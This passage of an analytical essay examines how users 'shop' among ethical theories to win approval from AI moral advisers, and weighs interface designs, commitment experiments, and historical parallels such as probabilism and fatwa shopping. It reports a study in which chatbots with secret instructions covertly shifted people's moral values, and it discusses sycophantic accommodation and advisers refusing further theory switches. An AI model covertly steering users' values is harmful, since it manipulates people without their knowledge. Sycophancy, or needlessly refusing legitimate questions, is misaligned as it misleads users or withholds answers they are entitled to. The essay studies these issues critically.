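A longer list of theories is more likely to include an endorsement, just as a longer search is more likely to find one. The apparent majority also depends on how the designer divides the theories, as does any count given in a flag. If the son's display separated act from rule utilitarianism, and Scanlon's social contract theory from Gauthier's, as many as four of seven verdicts could favour the move, instead of two of five, even though the theories themselves were unchanged.

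Ghosh and colleagues point out that role-playing games usually give players three to five active voices, because people can't follow many more. They also warn that users who choose the voices themselves may invite only disagreement they find comfortable. A son who could remove Kant's verdict from the display would have another way to shop for approval, so the designer should probably set the list rather than the user. Designers can bias a list too, but they choose it without knowing which case each user will bring.

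A display should also avoid making the theories sound more alike than they are. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models simulated the views of 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions that divide the philosophers. In a display, such false agreement could hide a theory's refusal or endorsement. They also describe an earlier experiment in which several AI agents with distinct positions shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. Two theories that permit the move might therefore feel like a group of supporters, especially if the adviser gives each one a name and a character.

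Order matters because people compare each verdict with the ones they have already read, and they may remember the first or last one best. If the son's preferred verdict came first, he could stop there, as he did when he was asking one question at a time, and he might give it extra weight if it came last. A simple remedy is to show all five verdicts on one screen in random order, with the tally below. On a phone, where only one verdict fits on the screen, the adviser could also put the tally at the top.

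The wording of each verdict should make its strength clear. "Permitted" means only that a theory doesn't forbid the act, but someone hoping for approval may read it as a recommendation. In the table of five verdicts for the son, utilitarianism on a strict reading requires the move, while social contract theory only allows it. The display should also state what each verdict depends on, such as the quality of the home. Long arguments may add little, since Krügel and colleagues found that people were no more likely to follow moral advice when it came with reasons. Reasons still help readers check a verdict, so the display could give one sentence for each theory and expand it on request.

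### Combining verdicts by confidence

A full display gives the user five verdicts but no method for turning them into a decision. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, recommends different methods for different kinds of theory. Where theories rate acts on comparable scales, it recommends choosing the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' ratings weighted by the user's credence in each theory. Where theories only rank the options, it proposes a Borda count. Each option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and these scores are then weighted by credence and added up. With only two options, this amounts to a vote in which each theory's share equals the user's credence in it.

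Suppose an adviser rates moving the mother, compared with staying, at −10 under Kantian deontology, −6 under care ethics, −4 under virtue ethics, +4 under social contract theory and +10 under utilitarianism. These figures are invented, and even a careful adviser would have trouble defending them, because there is no agreed way to compare a broken promise in Kant's theory with lost well-being in a utilitarian's. The vote below also counts a theory that only permits moving her as a vote for moving her. The table shows the results as the son raises his credence in utilitarianism and divides the rest equally among the other four theories.

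| Credence in utilitarianism | Credence in each other theory | Share of the vote for moving her | Expected choiceworthiness of moving her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | −1.2 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 47.5% | +0.2 |
| 40% | 15% | 55% | +1.6 |

With equal credences, both methods advise against the move. The expected value turns positive once his credence in utilitarianism passes 29%, and the vote favours the move once it passes 33%. An interface with a slider for each theory would let him find these thresholds in a few seconds, without rejecting any theory outright. Between the thresholds the methods disagree, so he could also pick the one that favours the move. Or he could leave the credences equal and persuade the adviser that his work abroad would help many people. If that raised the utilitarian rating above +16, equal credences would favour the move.

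Changing the weight given to a theory is harder to notice than switching theories. Someone who raises a weight from 20% to 30% can say he was only refining a rough estimate, whereas someone who moves from Kant to utilitarianism has plainly changed his standard. The result also looks like the output of a calculation, so it may feel more objective than a single theory's endorsement.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament replaces the sum with an imagined negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In the son's case, this bargaining could produce an option that he never put to the adviser. The Kantians might accept a move if his mother freely released him from his promise, and the utilitarians might settle for a job nearer home that did almost as much good. But he could still change the mix of delegates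 by changing his credences, and an AI adviser would have to invent the bargaining, which gives it plenty of room to favour its user.

An adviser could limit this kind of shopping by asking for his credences before he describes his problem. But he might guess what they would imply, and people who have never studied ethics may have no credences to report. A simpler safeguard is to leave out the sliders and show the threshold: "On these ratings, moving her comes out ahead only if you are more than 29% confident in utilitarianism and divide the rest equally." He would then have to ask himself whether he held those credences before he wanted this result.

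## Resisting repeated switching

An adviser that flags disagreement or displays every verdict still treats each question on its own. If the son in the care-home example asks again under another theory, or moves a slider, he gets another honest answer. To resist framework shopping, the adviser has to respond to the order of his questions. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on governing human-like AI, notes that each sycophantic reply may be defensible even though the pattern of accommodation is harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that content checks may pass many replies and miss repeated endorsement.

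### Five responses, from mild to strict

The mildest response is to name the pattern. When the son asks for the utilitarian verdict, the adviser could reply:

> This is the third theory you have asked about. Kantian ethics and care ethics both forbade the move. A utilitarian would probably permit it if the home is good.

The reply includes the endorsement he wanted, but also the refusals. On the assumptions used earlier, the probability that the move is acceptable, given all three verdicts, is 18%. If he had been willing to try three theories and remembered only that one of them permitted the move, he would put it at 60%. The reply makes no claim about his motives, so it burdens a sincere user very little. The dice experiments suggest that it may also do little to restrain a shopper.

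The adviser could go further and ask for a reason that doesn't mention the verdict: "What do you think is wrong with Kant's theory, apart from what it says about your mother?" The son may have no answer. But the question works better as an invitation to think than as a condition for getting the next verdict, because a shopper can easily borrow such a reason and a sincere user may lack one.

A more demanding response is to apply the new framework to the user's earlier questions. Suppose he asked in the spring whether his sister had wronged him by selling their father's boat, which she had promised him, to pay for a new roof. The adviser told him that a Kantian would condemn her, and he was pleased. If he now relies on utilitarianism, the adviser can point out that she needed the roof more than he needed a boat, so a utilitarian would probably take her side. He would have to give up the grievance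 or the theory, or explain how the two promises differ. This mainly discourages people who want a theory for a single occasion. It may not discourage him much, however, because he might gladly forgive his sister for the boat if doing so gets him the job.

The adviser could also have the son choose a framework before showing him any verdict, and then answer only under that framework. If he chose Kantian deontology because the promise troubled him, the adviser would keep its refusal. An endorsement from a framework chosen in advance is stronger evidence than one found by switching, but only if the user can't foresee the verdict, and most people can guess what Kant would say about promises. Asking the son before the job offer arrived would be better, though few people would choose an ethical theory for a problem they don't yet have.

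The strictest response is to decline further switches. After two refusals, the adviser could tell the son that it won't judge the move under another theory, and offer to talk about the home or about whether his mother would release him from his promise. A limit of two theories would cut the chance of finding approval for an unacceptable act from 83% to 51%. It would have stopped the son just before he reached utilitarianism, but it wouldn't affect a user who started with a theory that permits the act.

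These responses would affect other users too, including the daughter whose mother has dementia and wanders into traffic.

| Response | What the adviser must remember | What happens to the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the pattern | This conversation | She hears that she has switched once, and gets her answer |
| Asking for a reason | This conversation | She says the refusal was absurd, which is a good reason but not the kind requested |
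| Applying the theory to earlier questions | Past conversations | She has to defend verdicts that have nothing to do with her mother's safety |
| Choosing the framework first | Her choice | If she chose Kant, the adviser tells her to keep her word |
| Declining further switches | How many verdicts she has had | With a limit of two, she gets the utilitarian verdict; with a limit of one, she doesn't |

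### Experiments on committing first

The best evidence on committing in advance comes from economists who study conflicts of interest. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen had participants recommend investments to clients and offered them a commission for recommending one of them. Participants gave more biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterward. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Saccardo suggested that financial advisers could deceive themselves less if they learned about commissions later and had less room for ambiguity.

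Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, ran larger experiments, with 9,323 people in the role of adviser. Each recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B as a clue to its quality. She also earned a 15-cent commission if she recommended a particular product. When the draw favored one product and the commission favored the other, honest advice would cost her the 15 cents.

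In the first experiment, the researchers controlled whether each adviser saw the commission or the draw first. Among the 213 who faced a conflict, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Without a conflict, the order made no significant difference. Judging the product first therefore helped, but most advisers still recommended the product that paid them. In an additional test, advisers who saw both facts on one screen behaved like those who had seen the commission first. This is discouraging for a display of all five verdicts, because the son would already have the job in mind when he read it.

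Other advisers could choose the order. When the choice was free, 55% of a general online sample and 45% of people who worked in finance or law asked to see the commission first. The researchers then charged some advisers five cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Of those who had to pay to see the commission first, 41% did so, although that order exposed their judgement to temptation. Of those who had to pay to see the draw first, 30% did so, evidently to protect their judgement.

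Advisers got the order they wanted only 75% of the time, so the researchers could separate the effect of the order from the character of the advisers who chose it. Among advisers who got the order they wanted and faced a conflict, those who wanted to see the commission first recommended the commission-paying product about 20 percentage points more often than those who wanted to see the draw first. There was no gap among advisers who didn't get the order they wanted. Advisers who asked to see the commission first but had to look at the draw first were 9.8 percentage points less likely to recommend the commission-paying product than those who got what they asked for.

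Commitment worked even on people who had tried to avoid it. This supports making users choose a framework first by default, rather than offering this as an option. An optional setting might also attract the people who need it least, though this effect seems small. Advisers who were one standard deviation more selfish on a separate test were only about three points more likely to ask for the commission first.

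These advisers could judge the product before they knew which recommendation would earn them a commission, whereas the son knows about the job before he opens the chatbot. An AI adviser can hide its verdict from him but not his own interest in it, so he is more like an adviser who saw the commission first. The AI could follow the experiment more closely by asking him, before he mentions his own case, what a neighbour in the same position should do. Raising the stakes a hundredfold did not significantly change the results, but the commission was still only $15.

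### Confessors, jurists and auditors

Catholic theologians argued for more than a century about whether a person may choose the most convenient of several expert opinions. In 1577, the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed that when experts disagree about whether an act is sinful, a person may follow any "probable" opinion, even if the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion was probable if good reasons or respected authorities supported it. This doctrine, called probabilism, was meant to spare ordinary people from condemnation over questions that experts couldn't settle. But some later writers, whom critics called laxists, accepted opinions with very weak support.

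Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). In the fifth letter, a Jesuit explains that one serious theologian is enough to make an opinion probable, and that when theologians disagree, the narrator may follow whichever opinion suits him best. He adds that a confessor must absolve a penitent who has acted on a probable opinion, even if the confessor thinks the opinion wrong. A chatbot that always accepts the user's choice of theory is in much the same position as that confessor.

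The Church responded by setting a minimum standard. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions, including the claim that even slight probability makes an act safe. In 1690, Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, which would have forbidden people to follow even the most probable of the probable opinions. Alphonsus Liguori later defended an influential middle position that people could follow a lenient opinion only if it had about as much support as the strict one. The papal rulings officially barred the weakest excuses, but penitents could still choose their confessors, and nobody measured whether people behaved better. Under a rule like Liguori's, the son would have to show that the case for breaking his promise was about as strong as the case for keeping it, and couldn't rely on utilitarianism just because it is a respectable theory.

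Islamic jurists faced a problem even closer to framework shopping. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which recognise one another as legitimate, so a believer can look for the most lenient ruling on each question. Many jurists condemned this. The eighth-century scholar Sulayman al-Taymi is reported to have said that anyone who took every scholar's concession would gather all evil in himself. In the fourteenth century, al-Shatibi of Granada argued that the law is meant to free people from their desires, so choosing rulings by desire defeats its purpose. The fifteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Humam was among those who disagreed. He saw no clear basis in revelation for forbidding an ordinary believer to take the easier view.

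Many jurists who allowed movement between schools still forbade combining the schools' rulings. In a standard example, a man washes for prayer, then bleeds and touches a woman's skin. In the Hanafi school, bleeding cancels the washing but touching doesn't, while the Shafi'i school holds the reverse. He can't take one excuse from each school, because both require him to wash again. The son wouldn't break this rule by moving his mother, since he takes his whole verdict from utilitarianism. A broader version of the rule might forbid him from later appealing to Kantian rights to explain why he needn't give away his salary.

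These rules did not end the practice, and legislators eventually adopted it themselves. The Ottoman family law of 1917 and Egyptian laws of the 1920s borrowed from schools other than the official Hanafi one, partly to give wives more grounds for divorce. In 1993, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted the use of concessions under certain conditions, including genuine need. Asking whether each person has a genuine need distinguishes the daughter from the son better than counting how often they switch. People still complain of "fatwa shopping", and the internet has made it much easier to find another scholar.

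Some companies in the United States look for an auditor who will approve the accounting they prefer. The Securities and Exchange Commission allows companies to change auditors, but since the 1970s a listed company that does so has had to report recent disagreements with the old auditor. In 1988 the commission extended the rules to cover earlier consultations with the new one. The old auditor must also write a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company reported. From 1986, under a professional standard, accountants were also supposed to consult the company's existing auditor before giving a second opinion.

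The evidence is mixed, but disclosure seems at best to have limited shopping for favourable opinions. Before the 1988 rules, Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies changed auditors more often after an auditor had expressed reservations about their accounts, but that changing did not make a clean report more likely the next year. Lennox (2000) estimated what reports British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about switching, and concluded that the companies did shop successfully. Newton and colleagues (2016) found signs that American companies were still shopping for favourable opinions on their internal controls.

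It also depends on having an audience. Investors can read a company's filing, but nobody reads the son's chat history. An adviser could give him a record of all the verdicts to show his sister, though he would decide whether she saw it.

### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

Users can't shop for approval from an adviser that gives no verdicts. In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI assistant modelled on Socrates, which would help users reach their own moral judgements by questioning them. It would supply relevant facts, ask users to clarify their terms, point out faulty logic, test whether their views were ethically plausible, remind them of their limitations, and advise them on carrying out their decisions. It might ask the son what his mother thought he was promising and whether he had talked to her about the job, but it would never answer "permitted",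 however he rephrased his question.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend this kind of adviser. They distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. If a friend tells you it is raining, you rely on his word, but if he points at the window, you see the rain for yourself. They worry that people who defer to a machine on moral questions will get less practice and become worse at moral judgement. They also think a machine improves people morally only if it improves their motives. By that standard, an adviser that declined further switches could keep the son at home without improving him, and he might move his mother as soon as he lost access to it.

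According to Landes and colleagues, another advantage of inspiration is that it works even when the speaker doesn't understand the subject. A Socratic adviser might therefore help people without being good at ethics. But its questions can still favor one choice over another. "Have you asked her?" and "Will you regret turning this job down?" are both fair questions, but they push the son in opposite directions.

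There is little direct evidence that questioning helps with moral decisions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI system framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them directly. The son's logic may be sound, though, because his problem is his motive for seeking the argument. He could answer every question well and end up more confident.

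In their work on people who treat AI as an oracle, Cheng and colleagues propose asking AI for considerations instead of judgements, a middle course between a verdict and a Socratic interrogation. Instead of "Would it be wrong to move her?", the user asks "What might affect whether it is wrong?", and the model sets out competing considerations without choosing between them. Users could learn to ask such questions, and developers could train models to answer this way. The model's behaviour does seem to matter. In a study of sycophantic AI covering 95,000 messages from 1,015 people, models biased towards a particular perspective led users to hand over more of their judgements.

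They also tested a way of making people aware of their habits. The 52 people who donated their chat histories saw charts of how often they had asked AI to tell them what to think or do. Thirty-five expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less in this way, although only three of the 19 planned to change how they worded their requests. The published results don't cover what people did afterwards. A similar report, read when he had no decision to make, could show the son that he had changed theories a dozen times in a year, each time after a refusal.

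After seeing their charts, the donors said how they would like AI to answer subjective personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards being helped, and six towards being told. They might have answered differently before seeing the charts, or in the middle of a hard decision. One donor wrote that they tended to ask AI to decide when they were under stress.

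### Objections

The most obvious objection is that resistance is paternalistic, since an adult may ask whatever he likes about ethical theories and a chatbot has no standing to limit the answers. This objection has little force against pointing out the pattern, which gives the user more information and withholds nothing. It is a strong objection to refusing to switch theories again. What utilitarians think about promises is public knowledge, and a philosophy student comparing theories would need the answers that the adviser refused to give. The son's decision also affects his mother, but that is a better reason to raise her interests than to refuse to explain a theory.

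An adviser may also accuse a sincere user of framework shopping. Suppose its test flags 70% of shoppers and 20% of sincere users who switch theories after a refusal. If 60% of the people who switch after a refusal are shopping, 16% of those the adviser challenges will be sincere. If only 20% are shopping, 53% will be sincere. Nobody knows the real share. The adviser can avoid most of the harm by describing what the user did instead of guessing why. "You are looking for permission" may be false and insulting, so the adviser can say "You have now asked about three theories", which is true of both kinds of user.

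Commitment can also hold a person to a bad theory. The daughter who chose Kantian ethics before she thought about dementia would be stuck with a refusal that she has good reason to reject. The right theory might also be missing from the list. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the five frameworks in both their paper and the care-home table all come from Western philosophy and leave out communal ethics. Someone from a tradition in which the family decides together would have to commit to a theory from outside it. Sticking to one theory doesn't make a person's moral judgement sound, just as consistency didn't make the judgement of the model in that paper sound.

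An adviser could answer this objection by adding a requirement for switching, such as a day's wait or an explanation of what has changed. An exception for danger would let the daughter switch at once. The son could claim danger too, and the adviser would have only his word for it. But he would have to lie about his mother's condition, which is harder to excuse than changing his mind about Kant's ethics.

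An AI adviser can name the pattern using only the current conversation, but to apply a theory to the son's earlier questions it needs months of records about his mother, his sister and his money, which threatens privacy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes how companies may keep or reuse personal information beyond what users understand or authorise, and how that information can be used for targeted influence. A record of which arguments persuade a man to drop his principles would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate him. Six of the 52 donors in the oracle study said they would tell AI less about themselves in future. Storing the record on the user's own device, or deleting it once he has decided, would reduce the risk. Making the record optional would also reduce it, but the people most likely to shop for a theory could then switch it off.

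Finally, the son can open a new chat or switch to a rival company's product. Stanford reported that people still preferred the agreeable AI, so if only one company resisted framework shopping, it might lose him. American accountants dealt with this kind of switching by requiring the second adviser to speak to the first, but few people would want AI companies to share users' moral dilemmas with each other.

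Even a weak obstacle might help if it made the user notice what he was doing, though the commission experiments offer little support for this hope. A man who opens a new chat to get away from two refusals presumably knows why, and he may then find it harder to believe that he has thought the matter through. But in the experiments, people who deliberately chose to see the commission first, including some who paid to, still gave more self-serving advice when they got to see it first.

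### The adviser's own influence

An adviser that resists is also trying to change what its user thinks, and the change may last longer than anyone intends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. A second chatbot discussed four other acts with the participant but kept the conversation away from morality. Participants rated everything again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

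| Condition | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Both shifts were statistically significant and lasted for the two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants hadn't noticed the influence, though this is a weaker test than asking them directly.

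The shifts may also be smaller than they look. Very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The comparison scenarios started near the middle on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation. But the second chatbot did not discuss morality, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a case again. Participants' views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

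An adviser that resists switching would act much like the persuasive chatbot in this study, because it argues against what the user already thinks. The son asked about only one promise, but he might come away with a stricter view of promises in general and might not know where that view came from. An adviser that gave in to him could loosen his view for just as long.

Findings from other studies differ on how deep such changes go. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who saw an AI's moral judgements together with its reasons seemed to change their views sincerely, while those who saw only the judgements tended to dismiss them as a machine's errors. Krügel and colleagues had found that reasons made almost no difference. The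 donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* suggests that conduct may be harder to change than opinion. But the paper also cites a 2024 study in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

An adviser could at least disclose which side it is arguing for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested such warnings. One stated that language models can be persuasive and one-sided, and another added whether the AI had instructions to make the reader agree or disagree. Teng and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning. The adviser might tell the son, "I'm going to argue for keeping your promise, because you have told me why you want to break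 it." He could then allow for the adviser's bias, although he might also use the disclosure as a reason to ignore the argument.
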